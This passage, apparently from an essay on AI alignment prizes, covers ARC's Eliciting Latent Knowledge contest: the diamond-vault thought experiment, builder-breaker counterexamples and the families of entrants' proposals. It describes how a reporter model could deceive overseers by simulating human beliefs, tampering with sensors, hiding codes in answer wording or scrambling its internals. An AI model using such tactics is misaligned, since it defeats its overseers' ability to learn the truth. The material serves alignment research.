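The same complaint had come up in the second round, when a reader asked why a contest meant to stimulate new work should reward a 67-page paper that was already under way. Christiano evidently wrote the reply, since its writer expected to keep any money the prize did not pay out. His long-term aim was for people who do good alignment work to have plenty of money, and paying only for work that would not have happened without the prize would leave the money with him instead of a researcher. He also thought such a rule would distort the evidence of the prize's effect, because every winner would have to make it look as though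 the prize had made a difference.

This is a reasonable defence of a prize for good work, and it also explains why Garrabrant's and Kosoy's statements have some value, since their prizes did not depend on making them. But a prize run on these terms is a weak way to change what researchers choose to do, because it can do so only if people come to expect the prize.

### The case for committing in advance

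One commenter on the closing post argued that fourteen months was too short to judge the prize by whether it had produced extra work. If a few people produce most of the valuable research, a new prize will at first go to established researchers for things they would have done anyway, which the commenter accepted was a waste of money. The benefit comes later, once promising outsiders see a steady source of rewards and work to reach the established researchers' standard, which might take more than a year. Anyone who expects newcomers to beat the best existing work within six months is assuming that alignment is fairly easy and that many people are able to do it.

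The commenter therefore wanted sponsors to commit, when announcing a prize, to keep awarding it for a substantial period. Someone whose idea needs six months of thought has little reason to begin unless they trust that a prize will still exist when they finish. The organisers of the AI Alignment Prize never gave that assurance. They announced each round only when the previous one ended, so until July 2018 nobody could plan more than about eleven weeks ahead. One person who had missed the fourth deadline was preparing an entry for a fifth round when the organisers closed the prize.

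A commitment like this requires both money and trust, because the sponsor has to keep paying through disappointing rounds, which is when this prize stopped. The money is easier to commit, because the sponsor can promise to reward any entry above a certain standard and keep whatever isn't awarded. Three more years at $20,000 a year would have cost Christiano at most $60,000, and less if few entries were good enough. People's time is harder to commit. According to LessWrong, the organisers' time was one of the prize's two bottlenecks, along with its lack of prestige. Slepnev, who proposed the closure, said his main reason was that a project without growth is no fun to work on. A sponsor who wants to promise several years of prizes probably needs paid staff, or judges who have agreed in advance to serve that long.

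The argument for commitment is plausible, but the contest did not test it directly. The fourth round gave people more than five months' notice and drew no more entries than the third. That is weak evidence against the argument, because a single longer deadline is not the steady source of rewards the commenter had in mind. The Royal Agricultural Society's fixed three-year rotation offers some indirect support, though the schedule may only have made the prizes' effect on patents easier to detect.

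### Proposed redesigns

The most developed proposal would have split the contest in two. A conventional prize would honour the best work to raise the field's prestige. A separate fund would support people who couldn't get money elsewhere. It would pay as soon as an entry or nomination passed a quality threshold, deducting any salary, grant or other prize the author had already received for the work.

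The split would have spared newcomers from competing with professionals, but with the deduction, the fund might have paid little or nothing to Garrabrant and Kosoy, who were both affiliated with MIRI. Their statements are the best evidence that the prize produced anything extra. Existing funding is a poor guide to whether a prize will change what someone does. Deductions would also encourage people to understate their other support.

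The same discussion raised the possibility of prizes large and regular enough for a productive researcher to live on. The actual prize was far too small for that. Even if Garrabrant had kept all of the award he shared with Demski, he would have earned $16,500 in fourteen months. Supporting ten people at $8,000 a month would cost $960,000 a year, sixteen times what Christiano spent on all four rounds. At that scale, a sponsor would in effect be employing researchers without telling them in advance whether they would be paid. A grant would support the same work and cause them less anxiety.

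Other suggestions were cheaper. Sponsors could accept nominations, so that nobody had to submit their own work, or hold the contest every two years. They could also give small awards for good attempts that failed, which would help someone facing a month of work with little chance of success. Turner's story persuaded one participant that a competition for the best work did not suit beginners, who need gradual rewards, and that a flat subsidy for study and mentoring would do more. Several people then proposed paying mentors a share of their students' prizes. Others objected that the few researchers able to mentor were already doing so, and that paying them to do more would take time from their own research. Kosoy offered to mentor unpaid for about four hours a week and asked how to let people know.

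Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons of the prize within a month and asked readers to pester him if he didn't. Several reminders followed, but a reader who had sent one later searched his posts and found no write-up, and LessWrong lists none among its posts about the prize. Someone had also suggested surveying the applicants, which might have shown whether the early entrants had run out of ideas, become discouraged or never heard about the later rounds. The comments can't show this, because they come mostly from people who still cared enough about the prize to read about its closure.

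## Writing rules for an unsolved problem: the Eliciting Latent Knowledge contest

The judges of the AI Alignment Prize picked the entries they thought best. For its early 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge, ARC wanted to tell people beforehand what an entry had to achieve. This was difficult because nobody had solved the problem or could run an experiment to check a solution. So ARC published its objections to every method it knew of and offered money for a method that none of those objections would defeat.

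### Why an honest reporter and a dishonest one get the same score

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a vault that guards a diamond with so many traps and sensors that only an AI can operate it. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show if the AI carries out a given sequence of actions. People rate some of the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI searches for the actions whose video should get the best rating.

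The danger comes from the search, which depends only on the video. A sequence of actions that loses the diamond but leaves a convincing picture of it on the camera would rate as well as one that stops the thief. Extra cameras would help for a while, but the search would then favour actions that fool those too.

The reporter reads the predictor's internal calculations and is supposed to reveal such tampering. The owners train it on cases simple enough for a person to tell what happened, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault. ARC calls an honest reporter a direct translator. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they are inside the vault. A human simulator instead uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

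Suppose the owners ask whether the diamond is still in the vault:

| Situation | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theft visible on camera | No | No | No |
| Theft in the training data that fools the person | Yes | No | Yes |
| Undetectable theft after training | None | No | Yes |

Adding more cases that people label correctly will not separate the two reporters, and labelling mistakes make training favour the human simulator. If thefts fool the person in 1% of the training cases, the direct translator's answers will differ from 1% of the labels, while the human simulator's will match them all.

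Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that training would still produce the direct translator, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening. But they wanted a method that gave some assurance of this.

### The builder and the breaker

ARC looks for such a method by playing a game with two roles, which one researcher can play alone. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a world in which the method might fail, including how the predictor works internally and how people label the data. The builder explains what an honest reporter would do in that world, and the breaker describes a dishonest reporter that training could produce instead. The builder can then argue that the world is impossible, or that training would not produce the dishonest reporter there. If that works, the breaker has to find another counterexample; otherwise, the builder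 needs another method.

In most of ARC's imagined worlds, the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables that records how the probability of each depends on others. The person reasons with a different Bayes net, which may lack things in the predictor's. Real neural networks are much messier, but the breaker may assume a tidy network because a counterexample only has to be possible.

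The breaker does have to show a clear failure. Christiano and colleagues require an argument that the model understands the question, has the knowledge to answer it correctly, and still gives an unambiguously wrong answer. A thief swapping the diamond for a fake is a good example. If the model predicts the fake's appearance because it has tracked the swap, and can predict how people use the word "diamond", then answering that the diamond is in the room is a clear failure.

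Sometimes the builder wins a round. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) describes a failure story about an AI that makes all its predictions by simulating the world atom by atom, including the computer that holds its training data. The story was inconsistent because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a region that contains the computer itself. He then found a consistent version, in which the AI takes some shortcuts but still reasons in terms unfamiliar to people, and this brought back the original difficulty.

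### Breaking the complexity penalty

One of the more obvious methods is to penalise complexity. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, while a direct translator needs only the definitions of a few concepts. The builder proposes training the reporter to minimise

E + λC

where E is its error on the labelled cases, C is its complexity and λ sets how heavily complexity counts. Suppose it takes a million numbers to specify the human simulator and ten thousand to specify the direct translator. Both have an error of zero, so any positive λ favours the direct translator.

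The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. The human simulator still needs a million numbers, because people have not changed, but the direct translator now has to connect the word "diamond" to a predictor that works with molecules, then atoms, then fields. Each extra layer can make the definition longer. Once the definition takes two million numbers, the same penalty selects the human simulator. The builder has given no reason for the predictor to stay small, so the method fails. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example is not very realistic and that the growth could not continue forever, since the physical world has finite complexity. They think other mismatches between human and machine concepts could have the same effect.

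In a cleverer method, the builder penalises reporters that work with many predictors. A direct translator works like a dictionary for one particular predictor, so it produces gibberish if someone swaps in a predictor that works differently. The human simulator still works after the swap, because it uses only the video. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an Astral Codex Ten essay, compares this to catching a fraudulent translator of Chinese by playing a recording in Japanese.

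The breaker then describes a human simulator that has memorised its own predictor and gives nonsense answers when attached to any other. Memorising an enormous predictor ought to make this reporter very complex, but the breaker can choose one with a short description, such as a simulation of a great many atoms that all follow the same few laws.

### What an entry had to achieve

ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists nine features of this kind, including a predictor of unlimited size, a short description of it, and tampering that no later action can reveal. An entry had to work in a world with all nine, or show that some were impossible or contradicted each other.

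ARC promised $5,000 for any proposal that met this standard, even if ARC could break it by adding something new to the world. It offered $50,000 for a proposal it had not already considered that either seemed promising enough or needed a new idea to break. ARC could award amounts in between for promising ideas it already had, and for entries that supplied new counterexamples or clarified some part of the problem. People could enter several proposals, but ARC would not pay for each one separately. It promised only to pay at least what the best one deserved.

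An entrant could be paid without solving ELK, which made the entry condition much easier to meet. If Alice thinks she has a 40% chance of forcing the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to find a new counterexample, the $5,000 prize is worth $2,000 to her on average, or five days of work at $400 a day. Her chance of a full solution might be too small to justify one day. She also isn't competing for a fixed pot, because ARC promised to pay every proposal that qualified, though this exposed ARC to an open-ended bill. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000.

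The contest also required that a solution to ELK add only a little to the cost of training the AI, since otherwise a less careful developer could build a more capable system for the same money. Some readers found this condition confusing. One suggested rewarding the predictor for thinking in human concepts, which would make translation easy. But the most accurate way to predict might use concepts that people lack, so this restriction could make the predictor less accurate. One commenter replied with the assumption that training the reporter might cost 10% as much as training the predictor. Doubling the reporter's cost would then be tolerable, but making the predictor much worse would not.

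### Moving the bar during the contest

If several entries used a similar idea, ARC could post the idea with credit and a counterexample, which later entries also had to survive. This kept ARC from paying repeatedly for one idea, but it also favoured fast entrants. Someone could work on a proposal for three weeks and find that a comment posted the day before had disqualified it. ARC originally added to the risk by saying it might close the contest early if it received enough entries. One reader said this made them significantly more hesitant to start. ARC later said it planned to evaluate everything it received before 15 February.

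Anyone unsure of an idea could email ARC a rough outline. If ARC had time, it would reply that the idea qualified, that it might qualify if the entrant made it clearer and dealt with a particular problem, or that it was unlikely to qualify. This could help someone like Alice a lot, since she would learn her odds after a day's work instead of a month's. ARC also warned entrants that it doubted better training data alone could solve ELK. It expected a successful method to use information about how the reporter computes its answers, and it set a higher standard for proposals that used only the answers themselves.

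If a proposal is vague, its author can answer each objection by saying they meant something else. ARC therefore asked for enough detail to see how to implement the method. It made an exception for entrants who described a broad approach and gave a new counterexample to all of it.

### Paying for proposals that already existed

ARC also gave retroactive prizes totaling $11,000 for proposals from four people: $5,000 to David Dalrymple, $3,000 to Ramana Kumar, $2,000 to John Maxwell and $1,000 to Yonadav Shavit. It added the relevant counterexamples to its list, so new entrants could see what kind of proposal ARC would pay for and which ideas would no longer be enough to win.

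ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* responds to several of these early ideas. One idea was to have a second AI design an experiment, such as building an X-ray machine, that would show the owners their sensors were giving false readings. But the experiment could itself tamper and then reveal that tampering, making an untouched room look suspicious. The builder might reply that revealing old tampering should take fewer steps than tampering from scratch, so the owners should worry only when a short experiment reveals tampering.

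ARC's counterexample is a world in which tampering that took 10N + 100 steps takes N steps to undo. An experiment could expose 200 steps of tampering in 10 steps, but exposing 3,100 steps of tampering would take 300. That is longer than the 210 steps needed to tamper with an untouched room in the simple, 200-step way and then expose the result, so the owners would conclude that the room with the most tampering was safe.

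The retroactive prizes rewarded work that was already done, but they may have encouraged more. One recipient, who had been on LessWrong for about a month, wrote that the award made them want to try harder at ELK, and in the same comment tried to rebut one of ARC's counterexamples.

### Teaching and hiring

ARC had described its technical report as the clearest way to understand its problems and methods, and it wanted the contest to get people to work through them. It invited questions, however "dumb", and said that a major purpose of the contest was to support people until they understood the problem well enough to contribute. This explains why it was willing to pay for ideas it had already had. Finding one without help showed that a person could do the research, even though the idea added nothing to ARC's knowledge of ELK.

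ARC had two researchers at the time, Christiano and Xu, and wanted to hire more. A supporter who had reviewed a draft of the technical report said hiring was the main reason for the contest, and that ARC feared good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated the experience they needed. According to *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, ARC also offered winners a trip to California to meet each other and a chance at a job. For a newcomer, the chance at a job could easily have been worth more than the $5,000.

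### Whether a method should have to survive the worst case

ARC used the worst-case standard in its own research before it ran the contest. The standard suits a contest well because judges need to describe only one possible failure, which the entrant can then examine and dispute. They don't have to estimate how likely a method is to work on an AI that doesn't exist yet. Christiano and colleagues say this process also lets them test many methods on paper in the time it would take to implement one.

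The drawback is that a method that would work in almost every realistic case fails along with one that would never work. An entrant who later reviewed the contest thought it more natural to rank proposals by how much they reduced the chance of misalignment, and asked what ARC would do if very capable AI were only two years away. ARC's own plans lend this view some support, since Christiano and colleagues wrote that their best guess at a practical approach would use many of the ideas in their report, even though they had found a counterexample to each. A contest for the best practical combination of imperfect methods could have rewarded quite different work.

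ARC's main reply is that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability may break down soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to replace it. Christiano also defends the use of simple, unrealistic models. He has seen no alignment method that works because a model is messy, so he doubts that a method that fails on simple reasoning would succeed on complicated reasoning. This is a good reason to try simple cases first, but a weaker reason to reject a method outright, because the breaker's worlds are often extreme as well as simple. For example, the complexity penalty fails once the predictor is big enough, and nobody knows whether anyone will build one that big.

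The standard may also be impossible to meet. In 2021 Christiano put the chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story at 25% to 50%. He favoured doing experiments alongside the theoretical work because he thought there was a good chance that no big theoretical insights were coming. In April 2022, after the contest had closed, Xu put the chance of a complete worst-case solution to ELK at about a third. With odds like these, it made sense to pay for partial progress. Christiano would also count finding a simple case in which every known method fails as a success of sorts, because it would help explain what makes alignment hard.

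The clarity of the test depends on who decides whether a story is plausible. In the comments on *My research methodology*, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked Christiano how he could tell when a failure story was good enough to make him abandon a method. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone proves otherwise, which he called "a pretty low bar". But when another reader felt that one could object to any method because nobody fully controls what a model learns, Christiano replied that he wanted a description of how something bad actually happens.

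The contest rules left a lot to judgement. When computer scientists show that an algorithm runs slowly on a particular graph, they can write down the whole graph for others to check. Christiano accepts that nobody can specify a story about the world so completely. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) told entrants that the rules were not fully precise and that it would award prizes at its discretion. Afterwards ARC acknowledged "many fuzzy judgment calls". It had been unsure whether a counterexample counted as new if it had the same structure as an old one but different details.

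Soares thought ELK was not pessimistic enough. In a passage quoted in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, he objects that ELK seems to assume an AI gains most of its abilities gradually through training. He expects a sudden jump instead, after which the AI's concepts might quickly become unreadable to the reporter. If the reporter's abilities jumped as well, someone would have to keep it honest through the change, which is the problem ELK was supposed to solve.

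ARC's nine features allow for a predictor with very alien concepts but don't describe a sudden change of this kind. ARC also advised entrants not to worry about an original predictor that had learned something more complicated than straightforward inference, such as a goal-directed process. Christiano and colleagues had a rough plan for handling those cases later. They did not know whether the part they asked entrants to focus on was 5% or 50% of ELK's remaining difficulty.

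## What the 197 ELK proposals contained and how ARC judged them

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for training an honest reporter. It reports that 32 of them won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 earned honourable mentions worth $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000.

About 16% of the 197 proposals won a prize, and the average prize was roughly $7,800. The prize money averaged about $1,390 per proposal submitted. The AI Alignment Prize had paid about $600 per entry and took fourteen months to attract half as many entries.

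At Alice's $400 a day, $1,390 pays for three and a half days of work, which may be about how long a newcomer needed to prepare an entry. Holden Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board with almost no formal technical education, spent 20 to 30 hours understanding the problem and writing proposals. Ajeya Cotra, who had helped write ARC's technical report, guessed that 20 hours with the finished report would have given her about a 50% chance of winning $5,000. Experienced researchers needed much less time. Rohin Shah took about five hours to become familiar with the report and one more to produce an idea and its counterexample. The same prize could therefore pay an ordinary wage to a newcomer and thousands of dollars an hour to an expert.

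Early entries also earned more on average. ARC judged the proposals that arrived before 14 January separately, and Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists seven awards totalling $70,000 from a pool of 30 proposals by 25 people. Karnofsky's proposals would have earned another $15,000, but he was ineligible because he sat on the board. Excluding that $15,000, the first round paid about $2,330 per proposal, compared with about $1,220 for the remaining 167.

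ARC admitted that its standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest but did not say which half it judged more strictly. The gap might also exist because early entrants already knew the subject well, or because newly posted counterexamples had made it harder to qualify.

ARC sorted most of the proposals into families and credited people for the prize-winning ones:

| Family | Idea | Credits |
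|---|---|---|
| Useful to a second AI | Reward answers that help another model do a task | 16 |
| Fewer parts of the predictor | Penalise a reporter that reads too much of the predictor's state | 6 |
| Sequence of reporters | Start with a simple predictor and adapt the reporter in small steps | 3 |
| Compression | Shrink the predictor's state before the reporter reads it | 2 |
| Continuity | Penalise sudden changes in the answers | 1 |
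| Causal interventions | Force a change in one answer and check that the others still make sense | 1 |

The credits don't match the prizes exactly, because a team counts once and ARC was inconsistent about listing people who had several successful proposals.

### Two ideas that earned only honourable mentions

When a hacked camera hides a theft, a human simulator gives the same answers it would give if the diamond were safe, while a direct translator's answers change. Several entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, for example by measuring how much the answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

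A dishonest reporter can earn this reward by guessing. It works out which situations a person would consider possible after watching the video, then picks one at random, using irrelevant details of the predictor's state as the source of randomness. If a person would put the chance of theft at 1%, the reporter answers that the diamond is gone in 1% of such cases. Its answers vary with the predictor's state but carry no information about the diamond. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best proposals in the family got $1,000.

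Other entrants tried to recognise a human simulator by its contents. Such a reporter must contain a model of how people think, so another AI should be able to use its inner workings to predict human behaviour. Training could then penalise any reporter that helped with this prediction. ARC's counterexample is a human simulator whose workings are so scrambled that no other model can use them.

A commenter objected that scrambling a program this thoroughly takes an absurd amount of computation, citing an estimate of 10²⁷ years for a circuit that multiplies two-bit numbers. ARC replied that the breaker only has to assume that scrambling multiplies the computation required by some fixed amount. If it makes the human simulator a million times slower, the breaker can describe a world in which direct translation is ten million times slower. ARC also thought much simpler scrambling would defeat the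 actual proposals. The commenter accepted that ARC's reply was enough under the contest's rules but still expected the scrambling to fail in practice.

### Reporters useful to a second AI

More than half the credits went to an idea for fixing the reward for varied answers. Random answers are varied but should not be very useful, so training could reward answers that help a second AI do a task. Most of these entrants had the second AI reconstruct the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers. Others had it predict future observations, tamper with sensors, or defend them.

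Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar built the idea into the predictor itself. One part of their system receives the observations and answers questions about them. Another part has to predict the rest of the video using only those answers. If the answers only state what a person would believe, they leave out much of the information the system has, and its predictions should be less accurate.

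The simplest way to cheat is to hide a message in the wording. "The diamond is in the vault" and "the vault contains the diamond" mean the same thing to a person, but the two models could learn to use the choice between them as a code. The reporter could also put a code into its answers to questions that people can't check. Suppose there are twenty such yes-or-no questions, and the honest answer to each is "yes" 95% of the time. The honest answers then carry about 6 bits on average, where a bit is the information in one evenly balanced yes-or-no choice. Answers used as a code can carry 20 bits, so the dishonest reporter is more useful to the second AI.

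ARC thought these channels were essentially always available, so a proposal that failed because of them got only an honourable mention. Winning a prize required some defence, such as stripping out differences in wording, restricting the reporter to short answers, or requiring its answers to be consistent with each other. One entrant suggested passing every message through a model that paraphrases it.

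ARC then had to find a subtler code, in which the reporter picks a complete, consistent story about the world that fits everything a person can observe, and encodes its message in the choice of story. It might vary what is happening on the far side of the moon, since nothing else in the story depends on that. Banning irrelevant questions would rule out the moon example, but whenever people suspect tampering, what they can see also leaves many relevant facts open, including whether tampering is happening.

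Finding a code like this might take an impossible amount of computation. ARC had to assume that it wouldn't, and the proposals won prizes because this was a substantial new assumption about the world.

Researchers have since built systems that resemble this family. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a method in which one model describes another model's internal state, a list of numbers, in English, and a second model reconstructs the numbers from the description. The accuracy of the reconstruction measures how much information the description carries, so the two models might in principle also learn a private code.

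### Continuity penalties

ARC credited only Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, for continuity. In ARC's example, a robber puts a screen showing a fake picture of the room in front of the camera and takes the diamond. The first attempt to raise the screen takes one second, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. The tenth takes about two thousandths of a second, which is too quick for the camera to catch.

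The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, so a direct translator describes them almost identically. A human simulator reports a theft in the first nine but says the diamond is safe in the tenth, because the screen has disappeared from the video. Training could penalise such jumps by comparing the reporter's answers on pairs of cases where the predictor's internal states are close.

ARC had already rejected the idea of detecting hidden tampering by its similarity to visible tampering. In ARC's counterexample, an AI commits to a code computed from its next 50,000 actions and installs a device that cuts power to its motors if it departs from those actions. Changing one action would stop the tampering, so there would be no slightly different, visible version to compare it with. Marks's approach has an advantage here because it compares the predictor's internal states and does not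 need people to recognise similar sequences of actions.

The counterexample to continuity is a predictor that stores its knowledge as a list of sentences. Adding "not" barely changes the list but can turn "the diamond is in the vault" into its opposite. A direct translator's answers would then have to change abruptly, while a human simulator's might change more smoothly.

Training the predictor to represent the world more smoothly may not work, because the world itself doesn't always change smoothly. A tiny change in a ball's momentum can decide which side of a ridge it rolls down, and so where it is a few seconds later. ARC had not found a definition of continuity that avoided these problems. Its nine original features didn't cover them either. Those features concern the predictor's size, its unfamiliar concepts and the difficulty of detecting tampering, while this counterexample depends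 on how the predictor stores information.

### Compressing the predictor's state

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and an anonymous entrant known as P, proposed limiting the information the reporter receives. Another model could first compress the predictor's state into a short summary that is enough to answer a large set of questions but not enough to reconstruct the video. A direct translator could still answer from the summary, but a human simulator could not, because it has to reconstruct roughly what the camera shows.

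ARC answered that the compressor could do the human simulation itself. Before discarding the video, it works out how likely a person would consider each possible set of answers, then uses the shortest code for those answers. The summary reveals nothing about the video beyond what the answers imply, and it reproduces the person's mistakes. It can also be shorter than an honest summary because it leaves out everything in the predictor's state that people don't understand.

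ARC was less confident in this counterexample. The obvious way to build the code requires considering every combination of answers, and even a hundred yes-or-no questions have about 10³⁰ combinations. A shortcut exists in some settings, but assuming one exists where it's needed makes the world harder than the contest rules specified. This is why ARC awarded prizes in this family. It also thought the proposal made dishonesty harder, and expected that in practice the best compressor would translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.

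### Training a sequence of reporters

The earlier complexity penalty fails because the direct translator grows with the predictor and eventually becomes more complex than the human simulator. Derek Shiller, Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, and Oam Patel proposed training a series of predictors, each slightly more complex than the last, with a reporter for each. Training would penalise the difference between consecutive reporters instead of the complexity of the final one.

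Suppose the first direct translator, an honest reporter, takes ten thousand numbers to specify, and each new predictor adds five thousand. After 398 steps, the translator takes two million numbers, twice as many as a human simulator would. But if switching to the human simulator at any one step takes close to a million numbers, adapting the translator always takes fewer, because it needs only five thousand. ARC connects this with a common hope among machine learning researchers that a model trained early on to be honest will stay honest, because keeping it honest takes only small changes.

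However, a predictor can acquire a completely different way of predicting. ARC illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. A predictor could calculate every cell, or it could track gliders, which are patterns that travel across the grid. It might start by calculating cells, then add glider tracking that counts for 1% of its prediction, then 2%, and so on.

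The predictor's behaviour changes gradually, but the direct translator needs a full dictionary for gliders as soon as the second method appears. If that dictionary takes two million numbers and simulating a person for those cases takes one million, training favours the dishonest option. Training could then produce a reporter that answers honestly when the knowledge is stored in one form and simulates a person when it is stored in another.

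ARC considered the reply that the predictor might have its own way of converting gliders into cells, which the reporter could use. The breaker can assume that the predictor gains more from improving the new method than from learning this conversion. This counterexample depends on how a predictor develops during training. The nine features describe only a finished predictor, so they don't rule the proposal out.

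### Decisions near the line

Six credits went to people who proposed limiting how much of the predictor a reporter can read. This was the group where ARC had the most trouble judging whether a counterexample was new. The proposals rely on a human simulator needing the predicted video and a direct translator needing the earlier calculations that led to it. But a reporter that can choose what to read may need less information to predict a person's belief than to find the truth. ARC's report had already described nearly the same failure for a related penalty, but most of the proposals contained something else that needed a more complex response, so the decision was easier.

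For example, some entrants proposed showing each reporter a random part of the predictor's state, hoping that some reporters would get enough information to translate but not enough to simulate a person. Suppose translation needs 1,000 pieces of information, simulation needs 10 others, and each piece has a 99.9% chance of being included. A reporter then has about a 37% chance of getting everything it needs to translate. But 99% of the reporters that can translate can also simulate a person, and the breaker can raise that share by making translation more complex.

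An entrant also disputed one of the honourable mentions. The proposal reversed the usual direction of training. Instead of learning to answer questions from the predictor's internal state z, a model would learn to generate z from a question Q and its answer A. To answer a question later, one would compare the possible answers using Bayes' rule:

P(A | Q, z) ∝ P(A | Q) × P(z | Q, A)

If "yes" and "no" seem equally likely beforehand, but the model is a hundred times more likely to generate the observed state from "no", then the probability of "no" is about 99%. The entrant expected training to favour an honest model because it only has to turn the word "diamond" into the predictor's representation of a diamond. A dishonest model would also have to work out all the other situations in which a person would say they saw a diamond.

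ARC had grouped this proposal with those useful to a second AI. The entrant pointed out that the model learns to match real internal states, so hiding a code in them would make the match worse. ARC replied that it might have misunderstood the proposal, and several messages later realised that it had been discussing another submission by the same person. It then sketched a possible counterexample in which the model stops trusting the given answer once it has generated signs of tampering. This resembled an old counterexample, which might have justified the smaller award. But ARC said the sketch wasn't yet a formal description and the proposal seemed somewhat harder to break than the old proposal.

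That exchange took place after the results were out. ARC had already said that it had no doubt made plenty of mistakes and did not plan to correct them because it lacked the time. It also warned that failing to win a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value. The awards are therefore some evidence of whether ARC thought a proposal met the rules, but a losing entrant could learn little from the decision alone. For someone like Alice, who is trying to find out whether she can do this kind of research, a wrong rejection could do more harm than not getting the $5,000.

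### Why so many proposals were alike

When ARC opened the contest, it thought it had explored only a small fraction of a large space of possible training methods. Afterwards it reported that most proposals explored approaches it had also considered, and that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. Several did contain tricks, perspectives or counterexamples new to ARC, and the number and quality of the submissions surprised it.

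This would be a poor return for a sponsor who wanted new ideas. ARC didn't say how many submissions contained something new, but if ten did, it paid $27,400 for each. ARC also thought no submission deserved the top prize.

But ARC had also run the contest to teach people about the problem. Karnofsky thought he had met his goal of understanding the report well enough to criticise its details, though none of his "solutions" excited him as real progress on alignment. ARC would have paid $15,000 for his proposals had he been eligible. Another participant described following many apparent blind alleys and learning a few basics of modern machine learning along the way.

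It is harder to tell how much the prizes taught people who would not have learned this anyway. Some winners were already familiar with the field. Abram Demski, credited for causal interventions, had shared a first prize in the AI Alignment Prize, and Ramana Kumar and John Maxwell had won retroactive prizes from ARC. The list of winners doesn't show what anyone knew beforehand, and it leaves out people who learned a lot but did not win.

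The contest's design probably caused much of the convergence. Everyone began with the same long report, which explained ARC's own methods and gave counterexamples showing where they failed. Changing one of those methods slightly was a natural way to enter. An entrant who later reviewed the contest found it valuable but sympathized with the argument that it had reduced independent thinking about alignment.

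*How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), by Conjecture, an AI safety company that was starting a research incubator, described a similar problem across the field. The available feedback and mentoring focused on a few established directions instead of encouraging new ones. ARC might have received more varied proposals if it had described the diamond problem without its own attempts at a solution, but it would also have received more ideas that it already knew how to break.

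The convergence is weak evidence that ARC had found most of the good ideas, because the entrants had all read similar material and were trying to satisfy the same judges. If 197 people who had never read the report had arrived at the same few families, that would be stronger evidence that little else was easy to find. After about nine months of work on ELK, Mark Xu thought ARC had mostly ruled out a solution by a "simple trick", but he still saw several lines of research worth pursuing.

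The worst-case rules may also have hidden some of the contest's value. One group of proposals, outside the prize-winning families, involved training a model to imitate increasingly careful evaluators, in the hope that it would generalise to the truth. ARC objected that the model might learn to imitate an evaluator who was more careful than any in its training but could still be fooled. Labelling each judgement with the evaluator's quality would help, but the model might behave badly when given a label higher than any it had seen.

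*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a related method for language models. The method trains a model on oversight of varying quality, then tries to draw on what the model knows about an ideal evaluator. ARC's objection still applies to that final step, but the step might work on real models despite the counterexample. A contest that paid for experiments could have rewarded someone for testing this.

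People also built on each other's ideas, which made it harder to decide who deserved the money. David Dalrymple received a $5,000 retroactive prize for an idea influenced by an earlier comment from Scott Viteri. In a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, Dalrymple estimated that he would have been about half as likely to have the idea without Viteri's comment, and said he had asked ARC to give Viteri a quarter of the prize.

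He got this figure from the Shapley value, which divides credit by averaging what each person adds over every order in which they could join. If Dalrymple comes first, he adds half the value and Viteri's comment adds the other half. If Viteri comes first, his comment adds nothing by itself, and Dalrymple then adds the full value. The average is three quarters for Dalrymple and one quarter, or $1,250, for Viteri. Dalrymple believed ARC had made the transfer. Viteri also won $10,000 in the first round for his own proposal.

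## Judging essays without an agreed test: the AI Alignment Awards

ARC could reject an ELK proposal by describing a world in which it failed, but the judges of the AI Alignment Awards contests on goal misgeneralization and the shutdown problem had no such test. An entry could propose a method, define a problem more precisely, give a new example of it or point out a new difficulty, so the judges had to compare very different kinds of work.

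In the comments on *Announcing AI Alignment Awards*, the organisers said they would have preferred measurable criteria, other things equal, but they thought nobody had yet defined the core problems of alignment well enough for such criteria. They also offered money to people who could define the two problems more concretely.

### From 500 words to a prize

Entrants first submitted at most 500 words, and the organisers planned to ask many of the promising entrants for a longer version. Entrants could therefore find out whether an idea was worth several weeks of proofs or experiments before doing them. The limit also kept judging manageable, since the 118 entries could total at most 59,000 words.

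If many entries arrived, undergraduates and graduate students would screen them and pass the best to a senior panel. The announced panel was Soares, Wentworth, Richard Ngo of OpenAI, and Lauro Langosco, a PhD student at Cambridge who had led the first paper on goal misgeneralization. In the end, Langosco judged the first round with Thomas Larsen, David Udell and Peter Barnett, and Soares, Wentworth and Ngo judged the final.

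An old version of the rules, which the organisers had put online by mistake, gave 25% of the marks for understanding a core problem, 50% for explaining how the proposal addressed it or otherwise advanced alignment, and 25% for explaining the proposal's limitations. No criterion directly covered whether the proposal would work. An entry needed 85 marks out of 100 to reach the final, so one with full marks for understanding and limitations needed 35 of the other 50.

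The judges may not have used this scheme. The organisers replaced the document after a reader pointed out that it contradicted the contest website on the length of entries, the deadline and the judges.

The organisers also moved the deadline from March to May 2023. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, published that July, lists seven final prizes that add up to $61,000:

| Winner | Contest | Prize | Idea |
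|---|---|---|---|
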